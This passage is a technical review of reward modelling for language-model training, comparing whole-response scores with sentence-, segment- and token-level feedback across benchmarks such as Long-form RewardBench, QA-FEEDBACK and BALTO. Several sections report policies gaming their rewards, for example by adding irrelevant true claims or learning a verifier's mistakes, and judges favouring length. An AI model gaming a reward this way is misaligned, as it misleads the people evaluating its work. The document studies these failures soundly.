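In the first four tasks, a reward model is right only if it ranks the best of four responses above the other three, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The mathematics task uses pairs because there were often too few wrong solutions to make groups of four. Across all five tasks, guessing would score about 32%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a three-billion-parameter reward model, scored highest at 74.9%, while GPT-4.1 scored 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 scored 74.4%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

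The figures from Huang, He and colleagues don't clearly support their conclusion that reward models do much worse on long texts. The 22 models they list averaged 70% on the new benchmark and 72% on *RewardBench 2*, where responses average 312 tokens. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and labels, so even this small gap may be unrelated to length.

The labels are a further weakness, because language models made them for every task except mathematics. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen response beat the other three. Chen, Dong and colleagues object that this makes the benchmark circular as a test of language-model judges. However, GPT-4o gained no obvious advantage. When it picked the best response directly, it agreed with the labels only 47% to 60% of the time on the four non-mathematics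 tasks. The better responses were also longer on average in every task, so a reward model that favours length would score above chance.

Chen, Dong and colleagues used expert judgements instead, on outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. Their best combination of judge and instructions, Qwen3-Max with reference material, was right 67.4% of the time, and the average over 32 combinations was 56.4%. Accuracy fell with length on scientific surveys and one set of research reports, but not on creative writing, where some judges did better on the longer pieces.

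### Classifiers and generative judges

Long-form RewardBench compares two kinds of reward model, classifiers (the standard kind) and generative judges (language models that write their verdicts as text). The classifiers did well for their size, as the small encoders in TinyRM had in some subjects.

The judges averaged 78% on mathematics, compared with 70% for the classifiers. Huang, He and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which lets a judge work through a solution before giving a verdict. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash scored over 90%, although they describe the judges in general as doing so. The other five judges scored 70% to 80%, and the best classifier scored 78.7%.

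These results come from judges that read the competing responses together. Most did far worse when they had to score each response separately:

| Judge | Choosing the best response | Scoring each response alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 41.1% |

Ties explain much of the drop. The judges often gave different responses the same score, and Huang, He and colleagues counted any tie with the best response as a mistake. A tie is less harmful in training than a reversed ranking, but GRPO can't use it to favour the better response.

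*RRC* (2026) describes a similar problem in policy training. It compares a classifier and a generative judge trained on the same preferences, both with a three-billion-parameter Llama backbone. The judge ranked responses much more accurately, but using its output as a score in training improved results only marginally. *RRC* attributes this to a mismatch, since the judge is trained to compare texts while policy training requires a separate score for each response.

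Comparing responses side by side also has a drawback, because their order can affect the verdict. When Chen, Dong and colleagues swapped the order of the texts in pairs of medical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted its earlier choice 56% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 23% of the time.

### Errors inserted into matched responses

A reward model may rank two responses correctly without detecting a particular error, since the better response may also be clearer or more detailed. Huang, He and colleagues therefore built a second test from pairs of responses that differ only in inserted passages. Gemini 2.5 wrote responses to 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers inserted false statements or harmful phrases into one version of each response, and similar but true or harmless text at the same points in the other. Because both versions contain insertions, a reward model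 can't succeed just by detecting that something interrupts the text.

This test covered only two models, both from 2024. GPT-4o was fairly accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as the responses got longer. It also did worse on errors in the middle of a response than on those near the beginning or end. Language models show the same weakness when they search long documents for facts.

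The other model, the classifier Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was less affected by length but detected errors near the end better than earlier ones. Huang, He and colleagues suggest that the response pairs used to train classifiers differ mostly in their later text, so the classifier learns to give that text more weight. A policy trained with a reward model that has this bias could learn to make fewer errors in its conclusion than in its opening. They did not test a reward model that labels segments, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would detect early errors more reliably.

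The effect of length is hard to interpret because the number of insertions grew with it, from one in 1,000 tokens to eight in 8,000. If a long response contained all eight errors, GPT-4o did worse despite having eight chances to notice one, and it would probably have found a single error harder still. But the test has 7,200 pairs, which is exactly the number produced by making a separate pair for every insertion:

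$$2 \times 100 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 8) = 7{,}200$$

Each pair may therefore contain only one error. The published description doesn't make this clear, so the test can't show how length affects the detection of a single error.

As with image captions, real errors are probably harder to detect than inserted ones. In building its factual questions, *RewardBench 2* found that reward models had more trouble with a language model's natural mistakes than with subtle errors the model had been told to make. The responses a policy writes during training also differ in many ways at once. A reward model might give a lower score for a wrong date when two responses are otherwise identical, yet still prefer a response with that error to a duller one without it.

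### Long sources

A response can also be difficult to check because its sources are long. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests this with Long-RewardBench, a benchmark with source texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The researchers first tested four generative judges on two tasks. With less than 1,000 tokens of source text, most did well, and one was almost always right on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses.

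On the reasoning task, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% at 128,000 tokens, where guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy that far below chance suggests a problem other than poor judgement. Tang and colleagues found that with long inputs the judges often ignored the required answer format or gave explanations that contradicted their verdicts.

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, they find the passages that matter for a judgement, have a strong model judge the responses using only those passages, and then train the new judge to reach the same verdict from the full source. In the second, they train it to prefer explanations that agree with its verdict.

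This training raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 31.3% to 43.9%, compared with 40.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are still close to the 37.5% expected from guessing. The labels are also rough because they come from automatic measures such as word overlap with a reference answer. Reward models that label sentences or tokens have the same difficulty with long sources because they also have to find the evidence for each claim.

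### The 2023 comparison on QA-FEEDBACK

An early argument against whole-response scores came from experiments on QA-FEEDBACK, in which Wu and colleagues trained one reward model on workers' overall preferences and another to judge completeness. The preference model judged 57.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.9% for the completeness model. Wu and colleagues took this as support for their view that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a specific fault.

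The comparison is between a broad question and a narrow one. Both models give one score to a whole response, so it provides no evidence about scoring smaller pieces. The labels also differed. Wu and colleagues trained the overall-preference model on 14,981 human choices, excluding ties, and the completeness model on 6,821 pairs labelled automatically by a fixed rule. Such a rule is more consistent than workers weighing several faults at once, so its labels could be easier to predict even if people found the two questions equally hard.

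The 57.2% figure is still a reason for caution about overall preferences, because that model did only slightly better than chance despite having more than twice as many training pairs. But it comes from a small encoder in 2023 and short answers from one policy, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how well current reward models perform.

### Omissions, structure and tone

The main argument for a whole-response score is that it can reflect faults with no location in the text, such as a missing fact or a badly organised argument, and qualities that depend on the whole, such as a consistent tone. Local labels can also miss some faults that do have a location. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) finds that a reward based mainly on the number of supported claims rises when a response adds true claims that don't address the prompt. Such claims appeared in about two-fifths of the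 long responses from every method that answered at length.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether language-model judges that score a whole response notice errors in notes of medical consultations. They took notes that agreed with a transcript and either removed a fact or added or altered one. The judges then scored the original and changed notes separately. Across eight judge designs, the changed note scored lower than the original 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed, with ties counted as half.

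Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives the judge nothing specific to check. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of complete ones. The best of the original scoring designs flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete ones, which is little better than flagging notes at random.

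The original judges had to answer without written reasoning, which probably made the task harder. A Gemini judge allowed to reason flagged 19% to 21% of notes with omissions and less than 4% of complete ones. It was still much better at detecting added or altered facts.

These were general-purpose judges, not reward models trained to detect omissions. Wu and colleagues' completeness model suggests that such training can help, although the responses in each of its pairs could differ by several missing facts.

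The evidence on structure is more encouraging. Chen, Dong and colleagues had judges assess the organisation of scientific surveys averaging almost 29,000 tokens. Without extra guidance, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each agreed with human rankings 71% of the time, and GPT-5.2 agreed 42% of the time. Qwen3-Max's agreement rose to 82% when it was given a reference survey. On creative writing, where the preferences concerned style, creativity and emotional effect, judges were right 51% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

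A well-organised response can also mislead a judge. In one example, a user asks how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The response runs to about 12,000 tokens but gives only a few sentences to the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

### Judges that list errors before scoring

A generative judge can look for specific faults before it gives a verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges found the same faults as people by splitting human explanations of preferences into separate points and counting how many each judge listed. Even the best judges recovered only about 40% of the points.

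Some judges chose the right response for the wrong reasons. In one example, the prompt asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that people preferred. The o3 model identified that the other response was too long and left out the product's name, but o3-mini missed both faults and praised the preferred response's emojis and its heading, "Under 100 Characters".

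Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that required both a correct choice and reasons that matched the human ones. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 82.9% over two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% when training rewarded only the choice. A larger judge recovered 25% of the human reasons before training, 21% after choice-only training, and 37% after training with the combined reward. Responses in JudgeBench, one of the benchmarks, average only 446 tokens, so the gains may not carry over to long reports.

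*EnGRICH* (2026) also checks the judge's critique. One model lists one to five important points about a pair of responses, including any factual errors. Another model marks each point as covered, missing or wrong in the critique. The judge then revises its critique before stating a preference.

The final score can also depend directly on the errors found. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a judge of generated images of people trying on clothes lists errors as minor or major, and the score falls as they accumulate. Explicit counting was unreliable and in one case gave a perfect score to an image with visible faults, so the judge instead counts internally and gives a calibrated score with a short summary of the errors. For text, a judge in *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) is prompted to check every sentence for factual errors and report the share that contain one. The judge is also told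 to ignore structure and missing content, so the score loses the main advantages of judging the whole response.

A judge that gives only a rating may still process local errors locally. *Beyond Scores* (2026) examines attention inside models that judge summaries. The attention linked to an error stayed concentrated on the altered tokens when the edit damaged the summary's content, but spread to nearby words when it affected readability. The rating alone doesn't convey to the policy where the errors are, but a written list of errors can if the judge quotes the faulty text, as BALTO's evaluator does.

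## Fine-grained and whole-response feedback compared in training

Knowing where an error is helps training only if a policy learns more from the location than from a single score. To test this, researchers train several policies from the same starting model with different feedback. A fair comparison is difficult because fine-grained feedback usually changes more than the density of rewards, which is the number of points in the response that receive one. The labels may also contain more information than the baseline's scores, and training may use three reward models instead of one or a different rule for computing advantages. A difference between two policies shows the value of dense rewards only if these other factors are the same.

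### Toxic language

Wu and colleagues came close to such a test in 2023 with their experiment on toxic language. They used PPO to train two copies of GPT-2 large to continue sentences from a collection of 100,000 web prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The rewards came from Perspective's toxicity scores. One policy received a single reward for the whole continuation, and the other received the change in toxicity after each sentence. Those changes add up to the whole-response reward minus a constant, so the two policies had the same goal.

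For the test, each policy wrote four continuations of every prompt. Wu and colleagues took the most toxic of the four, then averaged over all prompts and three training runs:

| Policy | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger version of GPT-2, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. The whole-response reward cut toxicity by 32% and the sentence rewards cut it by 58%, both with almost no loss of fluency. Two older methods, which steer the model's word choices without reinforcement learning, lowered toxicity to 0.154 and 0.136 but raised perplexity above 22.

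The size of this gap is surprising, because in theory the two kinds of reward can produce identical updates. PPO builds its advantages from surprises, meaning the reward at a token plus the change in the value model's prediction. Let $E_t$ be the expected toxicity of the finished text before token $t$, and let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the toxicity before and after the current sentence. With a perfect value model and no discounting, the surprise at the sentence's last token is

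$$\text{whole response:}\quad (1 - E_{t+1}) - (1 - E_t) = E_t - E_{t+1}$$

$$\text{each sentence:}\quad (P_0 - P_1) + (P_1 - E_{t+1}) - (P_0 - E_t) = E_t - E_{t+1}$$

The benefit must therefore come largely from the value model's imperfections. Wu and colleagues used GPT-2 base, a smaller network than the policy, because GPU memory was limited. This network has to keep track of all the toxicity so far when the reward covers the whole response. With sentence rewards, the policy has already received the penalty for earlier sentences, so the value model has to predict only the remaining rewards.

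The experiment is good evidence that dense rewards can speed up training, but the continuations had at most 48 tokens, or about two or three sentences, so the dense arm received only one or two more rewards per response than the baseline. It also required more calls to Perspective, so its advantage is smaller when measured per call than per training step.

### Answers to factual questions

In their experiment on QA-FEEDBACK, Wu and colleagues changed much more at once. The baseline policy learned from one reward model trained on workers' overall preferences. The fine-grained policy learned from three, which scored relevance, facts and completeness. Both started from the same T5-large model, which had already learned from 1,000 human-written answers. A fourth policy learned from human-written answers to all the training questions and had no reinforcement learning. The reward models gave these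 scores on the test set:

| Policy | Relevant sub-sentences | Correct sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Three fine-grained reward models | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| All human-written answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.04 |

These scores favour the fine-grained policy, because it trained on the same three reward models that produced them. The human evaluation is more informative. Workers marked errors in answers to 200 test questions and found less irrelevance and fewer factual errors in the fine-grained policy's answers than in the baseline's. The baseline made many fewer factual errors than the starting model, but more of its text was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. On completeness, workers preferred the fine-grained policy's answer for 39 questions and the baseline's for 19, and called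 the rest ties. If the policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

Overall preferences were much closer. Workers preferred the fine-grained policy's answer on 61 questions (30.5%) and the baseline's on 49 (24.5%), and the remaining 45% were ties. Two equally good policies would produce a split at least this uneven almost 30% of the time. The baseline had the advantage of training directly on overall preferences, so even a tie on this measure is a respectable result for the fine-grained policy.

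The experiment can't show why the fine-grained policy did better. That policy's reward models used different labels, gave rewards at more points and separated three kinds of fault. They were also more accurate at their narrower tasks than the preference model was at its own. Training another policy on the weighted total of the same three reward models' scores, given only at the end of the response, would have separated some of these causes. If that policy had matched the fine-grained one, the benefit would have come from better information rather than from more frequent rewards.

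The extra reward models added only about 1% to training time. The fine-grained policy's answers averaged about 99 words or tokens (the unit is unclear), so this experiment also provides little evidence about long reports.

### One verifier, several ways to use it

Li and colleagues kept the information more nearly equal in their 2026 comparison. Every reinforcement learning arm sampled eight responses per prompt and used the same verifier, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to extract and check claims. The arms differed in what they did with the verdicts. In two of them, GRPO gave every token in a response the same advantage, based either on a pass-or-fail score or on the share of claims that were correct. FSPO and BALTO instead used the verdicts to treat parts of a response differently. The table gives the combined score for faithfulness and informativeness, which Li and colleagues call the Q-Score:

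| Policy and test | Untrained | Pass or fail | Share of correct claims | FSPO | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ConFiQA | 68.2 | 86.8 | 90.0 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, RAGTruth | 40.4 | 49.9 | 67.9 | 62.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, financial questions | 34.6 | 35.3 | 46.9 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, ConFiQA | 80.3 | 94.2 | 81.7 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, RAGTruth | 62.2 | 19.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
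| Qwen3-4B, financial questions | 57.1 | 19.1 | 34.1 | 33.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RAGTruth | 39.6 | 33.9 | 48.9 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, financial questions | 41.9 | 38.9 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 48.4 |

BALTO scored highest among the trained policies in all eight settings. The fairest comparison is with training on the share of correct claims, a whole-response score that uses almost the same information. BALTO beat this baseline by 1.1 to 17.9 points.

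The measured benefit of token-level feedback depends on which whole-response baseline it is compared with. Scoring a response by its share of correct claims is more informative than scoring it pass-or-fail, but the rewards are no denser. In five of the eight settings, this change raised the Q-Score more than the further change to BALTO did. With Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth, it added 18.0 points, and BALTO added another 2.1. If Li and colleagues had used only the pass-or-fail baseline, all 20.1 points would have seemed to come from token-level feedback.

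Even the fairest comparison changes more than the density of the feedback. BALTO also uses the verifier to identify the exact words that are wrong, and it sets advantages by a fixed rule instead of comparing responses within a group. Its lead therefore reflects the combined effects of slightly better information, denser feedback and a different update rule.

Some of the leads are also small given the size of the tests. The percentages for the two Qwen models on the financial questions are all consistent with a test set of 133 questions. If the set is that size, the Qwen3-8B policy trained with BALTO gave 123 responses without a hallucination, and the one trained on the share of correct claims gave 122. BALTO's lead in this comparison comes almost entirely from informativeness, with 77 sufficiently informative responses against 68. If the two sets of responses are treated as independent samples,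 the 6.7-point lead in Q-Score is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 6 points.

The RAGTruth percentages are consistent with a set of 450 questions. With Qwen3-8B, the 2.1-point lead in Q-Score is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points, but the gain in faithfulness from 92.0% to 98.4% is far too large to be sampling noise.

#### When the untrained model scores higher

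With Qwen3-4B, the untrained model had a higher Q-Score than every trained policy on both RAGTruth and the financial questions. However, the measure favours the untrained model. A response counts as informative if it makes at least as many claims as the untrained model's, so the untrained model automatically scores 100% on informativeness.

Suppose a second set of responses were sampled from the untrained model and scored the same way. Because both sets come from the same model, a response in the second set would have more claims than its counterpart in the first as often as it had fewer. The second set's informativeness would therefore be 50% plus half the share of ties. If a fifth of the pairs were ties, informativeness would be 60%, and the untrained model's Q-Score on the financial questions would fall from 57.1 to about 34, below BALTO's 37.3.

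The low scores still reflect a real drawback. On the financial questions, BALTO raised Qwen3-4B's faithfulness from 57.1% to 88.7%, but only 42.1% of its responses had as many claims as the untrained model's. The policy trained on the share of correct claims was less faithful, at 78.2%, and about equally informative, with 43.6% of its responses matching the untrained model's number of claims.

#### Token labels that did worse than one score

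Token labels can also train a worse policy than a whole-response score. When Li and colleagues gave supported tokens no reward or a fixed one, each Qwen3-8B policy had a lower Q-Score than the one trained on the share of correct claims, on all three tests:

| Feedback | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, share of correct claims | 90.0 | 67.9 | 46.9 |
| Token labels, no reward for supported tokens | 84.2 | 55.0 | 28.2 |
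| Token labels, fixed reward of 0.3 | 78.3 | 45.5 | 25.3 |
| Token labels, fixed reward of 1 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.4 |
| Token labels, balanced reward | 93.8 | 70.0 | 53.6 |

These are the clearest negative results for fine-grained feedback in this group of experiments. The verifier located errors equally well in all four token-level arms, but only the balanced rule beat the single score. A developer with good token labels but no good rule for using them may do better by averaging them into one score.

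#### Checks that don't depend on the verifier

The same verifier supplied the rewards, graded faithfulness and counted the claims. This benefits every reinforcement learning arm, but most of all the one whose model most thoroughly learns what the verifier rewards, including its mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore added other measures.

DeepSeek-v3.2 compared each rival policy's answers with BALTO's, in both orders. For Qwen3-8B, the whole-response policy, trained on the share of correct claims, won 37.2% of comparisons on both RAGTruth and the financial questions. For Qwen3-4B, it won 35.2% on RAGTruth and 57.7% on the financial questions. Because the formula counts a tie as a failure to win, a figure a little below 50% doesn't show that BALTO won more often, but 57.7% shows a clear preference for the whole-response policy on that test, the opposite of the Q-Score result.

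On ConFiQA, where the passages contradict well-known facts, a program checks answers by matching text. With Qwen3-8B, BALTO's accuracy was 80.2, compared with 74.4 for the policy trained on the share of correct claims and 66.4 for FSPO. With Qwen3-4B, the three policies scored 38.6, 37.8 and 36.3. A score below 50 means that more answers contained the well-known fact than gave only the answer in the passages. However, the verifier judged 99.0% of BALTO's Qwen3-4B answers free of hallucinations. The program penalizes answers that mention both facts, which may explain part of this disagreement. The rest would mean that the verifier missed many answers that ignored the passages.

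The models were also tested on MT-RAG, which measures word overlap with reference answers. The model trained with BALTO had a token F1 of 40.4, compared with 38.4 for the model rewarded for its share of correct claims and 36.3 for the model before this training. This supports BALTO without relying on a language model as judge, although word overlap is a rough measure of quality.

Asking the verifier for the exact faulty words made it take 3% longer, which added about 1% to the time of a training step. Developers who already check claims can therefore get finer labels with little extra time. The paper doesn't report response lengths, so its results can't show whether BALTO's lead grows or shrinks as responses get longer.

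### Chat with the same preferences in every arm

In chat experiments, researchers can hold the labels constant by training whole-response and segment reward models on the same preference pairs. Yin and colleagues trained one reward model for each unit (whole response, sentence, segment and token) on a public preference dataset, then used each with PPO to train a policy from Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

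Language models judged the resulting policies on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and its main score is a win rate against a reference model, adjusted for response length. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts and uses a win rate without this adjustment.

| Reward | AlpacaEval, adjusted | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard length in tokens |
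|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9 | 14.4 | 25.1 | 7.33 | 490 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 29.1 | 31.3 | 7.46 | 623 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.9 | 32.8 | 7.51 | 671 |
| Token | 27.8 | 26.5 | 27.2 | 7.58 | 533 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 7.65 | 593 |
| Segment model, one reward at the end | 27.2 | 28.2 | 30.9 | 7.38 | 620 |

Segment rewards did best on all the quality measures, but smaller units were not always better. Sentence rewards made responses longer, which raised the unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval but lowered the length-adjusted one. Token rewards made responses shorter than whole-response rewards did, which lowered the unadjusted win rate and raised the adjusted one. Part of the difference in win rate between units therefore comes from response length rather than quality.

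The last row is the most useful control in these experiments. Yin and colleagues kept the segment arm's reward model, labels and optimiser, but gave the policy only the average of the segment rewards, at the end of the response. This did about as well as the ordinary whole-response reward, so the segment model was not simply better at measuring quality. Rewarding each segment separately added 3.9 points on AlpacaEval, 3.1 on Arena-Hard and 0.27 on MT-Bench.

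With 500 prompts, the 3.1-point difference on Arena-Hard is about the size of its standard error, although the difference is in the same direction on all three benchmarks. The control also changes the total reward, because it averages the rewards that the segment arm adds up.

The segment arm also depended on a special adjustment. PPO is more stable when developers rescale rewards, usually by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Yin and colleagues found that both quantities change over the course of a response, so they fitted each to the relative position $p$, which runs from just above 0 to 1 at the end:

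$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma$$

Without rescaling, the segment policy scored 19.6 on AlpacaEval, barely above the untrained model and well below the whole-response policy. Rescaling with the mean and standard deviation of all segment rewards gave 17.3. Getting this one detail of the update wrong removed the benefit of denser rewards, as with BALTO's rule for supported tokens.

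Other policies gave more consistent results in favour of small units. The table includes an update that Yang and colleagues added to their earlier paper in January 2025:

| Policy | Reward | AlpacaEval, adjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3.1-mini, before preference training | Whole response | 19.4 | 19.5 | 7.26 |
| | Token | 22.5 | 23.2 | 7.43 |
| | Segment | 26.2 | 28.5 | 7.49 |
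| Llama-3 8B, before preference training | Whole response | 21.2 | 18.7 | 7.11 |
| | Token | 23.8 | 26.0 | 7.13 |
| | Segment | 25.1 | 30.4 | 7.15 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Whole response | 40.8 | 36.6 | 7.76 |
| | Token | 45.8 | 49.3 | 7.93 |

Token rewards beat whole-response rewards on every benchmark with these three policies, so the poor Arena-Hard result with Phi3-mini may be an exception. The largest gain is 12.7 points, on Arena-Hard with Llama-3.1, but the update doesn't report response lengths, and Arena-Hard doesn't adjust for them. With Llama-3 8B, answers averaged 622 tokens for the token policy and 513 for the whole-response policy, which may account for some of the token policy's lead.

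Matching the labels between fine-grained and whole-response training takes more care when a stronger model supplies them. *TLCR* trained Llama-2-7B on conversations and took its token labels from GPT-4's edits. A policy trained on those labels could do better simply because GPT-4 had contributed to its feedback. *TLCR* therefore also trained an ordinary whole-response reward model on pairs of rejected responses and GPT-4's edited versions, which gave the baseline access to the same edits. The question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues had no comparable baseline.

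### Small gains in document retrieval

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward on a very different task in *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval*. Their policy, based on T5-base, finds a document by writing its identifier, such as a title and web address. One example, "pharmacy technician salaries www.glassdoor.com", is ten tokens long. An identifier is either right or wrong, so a whole-response reward arrives only after the last token.

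The token reward compares the policy's hidden states with those of the starting model as it processes the correct identifier. The more similar the two hidden states at a position, the higher the reward there. Every token also gets a bonus of 2 if the finished identifier is correct, and each token beyond the correct length costs 0.5. The table shows how often the right document came first in two tests, with GRPO as the optimiser in both reinforcement learning arms:

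| Training | MS MARCO, titles and addresses | Natural Questions, numerical codes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Whole-response reward | 39.1% | 48.8% |
| Token reward | 39.6% | 50.0% |

The whole-response reward provided most of the improvement over supervised training, and token rewards added 0.5 and 1.2 points. On Natural Questions, restricting the policy to valid identifiers during training added 4.8 points, and switching the token-level method from PPO to GRPO added about 0.8.

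The formula also makes it doubtful that precise credit assignment produced the gain. Zhao and colleagues take the hidden state at each position before the policy chooses the token there. The similarity reward for the fourth token, for example, depends on the first three tokens but not on the fourth. Under GRPO, each token's advantage uses only the reward at its own position, so later rewards can't correct this.

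In the pharmacy example, 8,980 valid identifiers are possible before the policy writes the first token, and only 8 remain once it has written "pharmacy". The first token is the most important choice, but every candidate gets the same similarity reward because the hidden state before it is the same. Only the bonus for a correct identifier, which is a whole-response reward, can favour the right first token. The policy's probability of writing "pharmacy" still rose from 0.52 to 0.86 over training.

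### A token-level value model at equal quality

In Nikulkov's PPO experiment, token scores made training more efficient but did not improve the resulting policy. He trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses of up to 1,024 tokens and used TCRM both as the reward model and as the basis for PPO's value model. The reward came only from the last token, so the experiment tested the effect of better predictions during the response, not of denser rewards.

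An ordinary value model needed 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate, while TCRM was accurate from the start. In one version, Nikulkov kept TCRM frozen and used it as both the reward model and the value model. This reduced peak memory from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes and the time per step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds. Scores from a separate reward model remained comparable with those for ordinary PPO, and the policy moved 26% less far from the starting model.

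A second version, which added a small set of trainable weights to TCRM for the value model, saved the same amount of memory but no time. Nikulkov had Gemini 3 Pro compare this version's answers with ordinary PPO's on 1,000 prompts. Gemini preferred the TCRM policy's answer 33.7% of the time and the ordinary policy's 34.3%, and the rest were ties or inconsistent verdicts. The judge's finding of equal quality does not cover the frozen version, which gave the 19% saving in time.

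The equal quality is limited evidence about credit assignment because Nikulkov set PPO's $\lambda$ to 1. This setting spreads the penalty for a wrong word over the correct text before it, even when the value model is perfect. Accurate predictions can then make the updates less noisy, but they can't confine the penalty to the wrong words. TCRM might be able to do that with a lower $\lambda$.

### How much data each kind of feedback needs

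Wu et al. and Li et al. both found that policies improved in fewer training steps with finer feedback. A simplified case shows when to expect this. Suppose a policy writes a response of $L$ sentences, each independently correct with probability ½, and the score is the number of correct sentences. Let $x_j$ be +½ if sentence $j$ is correct and −½ if it is wrong. The score minus its average is then $S = x_1 + \dots + x_L$.

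Suppose also that the policy has a separate weight for each sentence. With a whole-response score, one response changes the weight for sentence $j$ in proportion to $x_j S$, which has

$$E[x_j S] = \tfrac{1}{4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Var}(x_j S) = \frac{L-1}{16}$$

The average is the useful part of the update, and all the noise comes from the other $L-1$ sentences. Reducing the standard error to half the average takes $4(L-1)$ responses, which is 76 for a response of 20 sentences and 396 for one of 100. With accurate sentence labels, the update is $x_j^2$, which is always ¼, so one response is enough.

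The number of responses needed levels off with length if one shared habit determines all the sentences, such as a tendency to state figures that the source doesn't contain. The policy then has a single weight, which changes in proportion to $S^2$. The average of $S^2$ is $L/4$ and its variance is $L(L-1)/8$, so reaching the same precision takes $8(L-1)/L$ responses, which is fewer than eight at any length. Real policies lie between these extremes, since different sentences draw on many of the same weights. Whole-response feedback should therefore correct general habits fairly well and many unrelated errors poorly.

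A pass-or-fail score needs far more data than a count. In the same example, a policy would get all 20 sentences right about once in a million responses. Li and colleagues prove a related result for GRPO: if a response passes with probability $p$, the size of the average update is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

BALTO's factor is proportional to $1-p$, the share of responses that contain an error. The untrained Qwen3-8B passed 34.6% of the time on the financial questions, which gives GRPO a factor of 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. Rare success was therefore not a problem on average, although it could be for the hardest prompts. A report of 100 sentences, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, would pass only 0.6% of the time. GRPO's factor would then be 0.08, while BALTO's would be 0.99. A graded score such as the share of correct claims avoids much of this problem without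 token labels.

These calculations assume accurate labels. More responses average out the random noise in a whole-response update, but they don't correct the errors of a verifier that consistently marks the same true statements as false. Finer feedback can therefore require less data and still train a worse policy, as it did when Li and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of the supported tokens.

The calculations predict the largest benefit for long responses with many unrelated errors, but the experiments with known lengths used much shorter text. They used identifiers of around ten tokens, continuations of at most 48 tokens, answers of about 99 words or tokens, chat responses averaging 500 to 700 tokens, and, in Nikulkov's work, responses limited to 1,024 tokens. Responses in Long-form RewardBench average about three times that limit. Whole-response updates should be noisier at that length,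 but verifiers also have more claims to check and more chances to penalise correct text.
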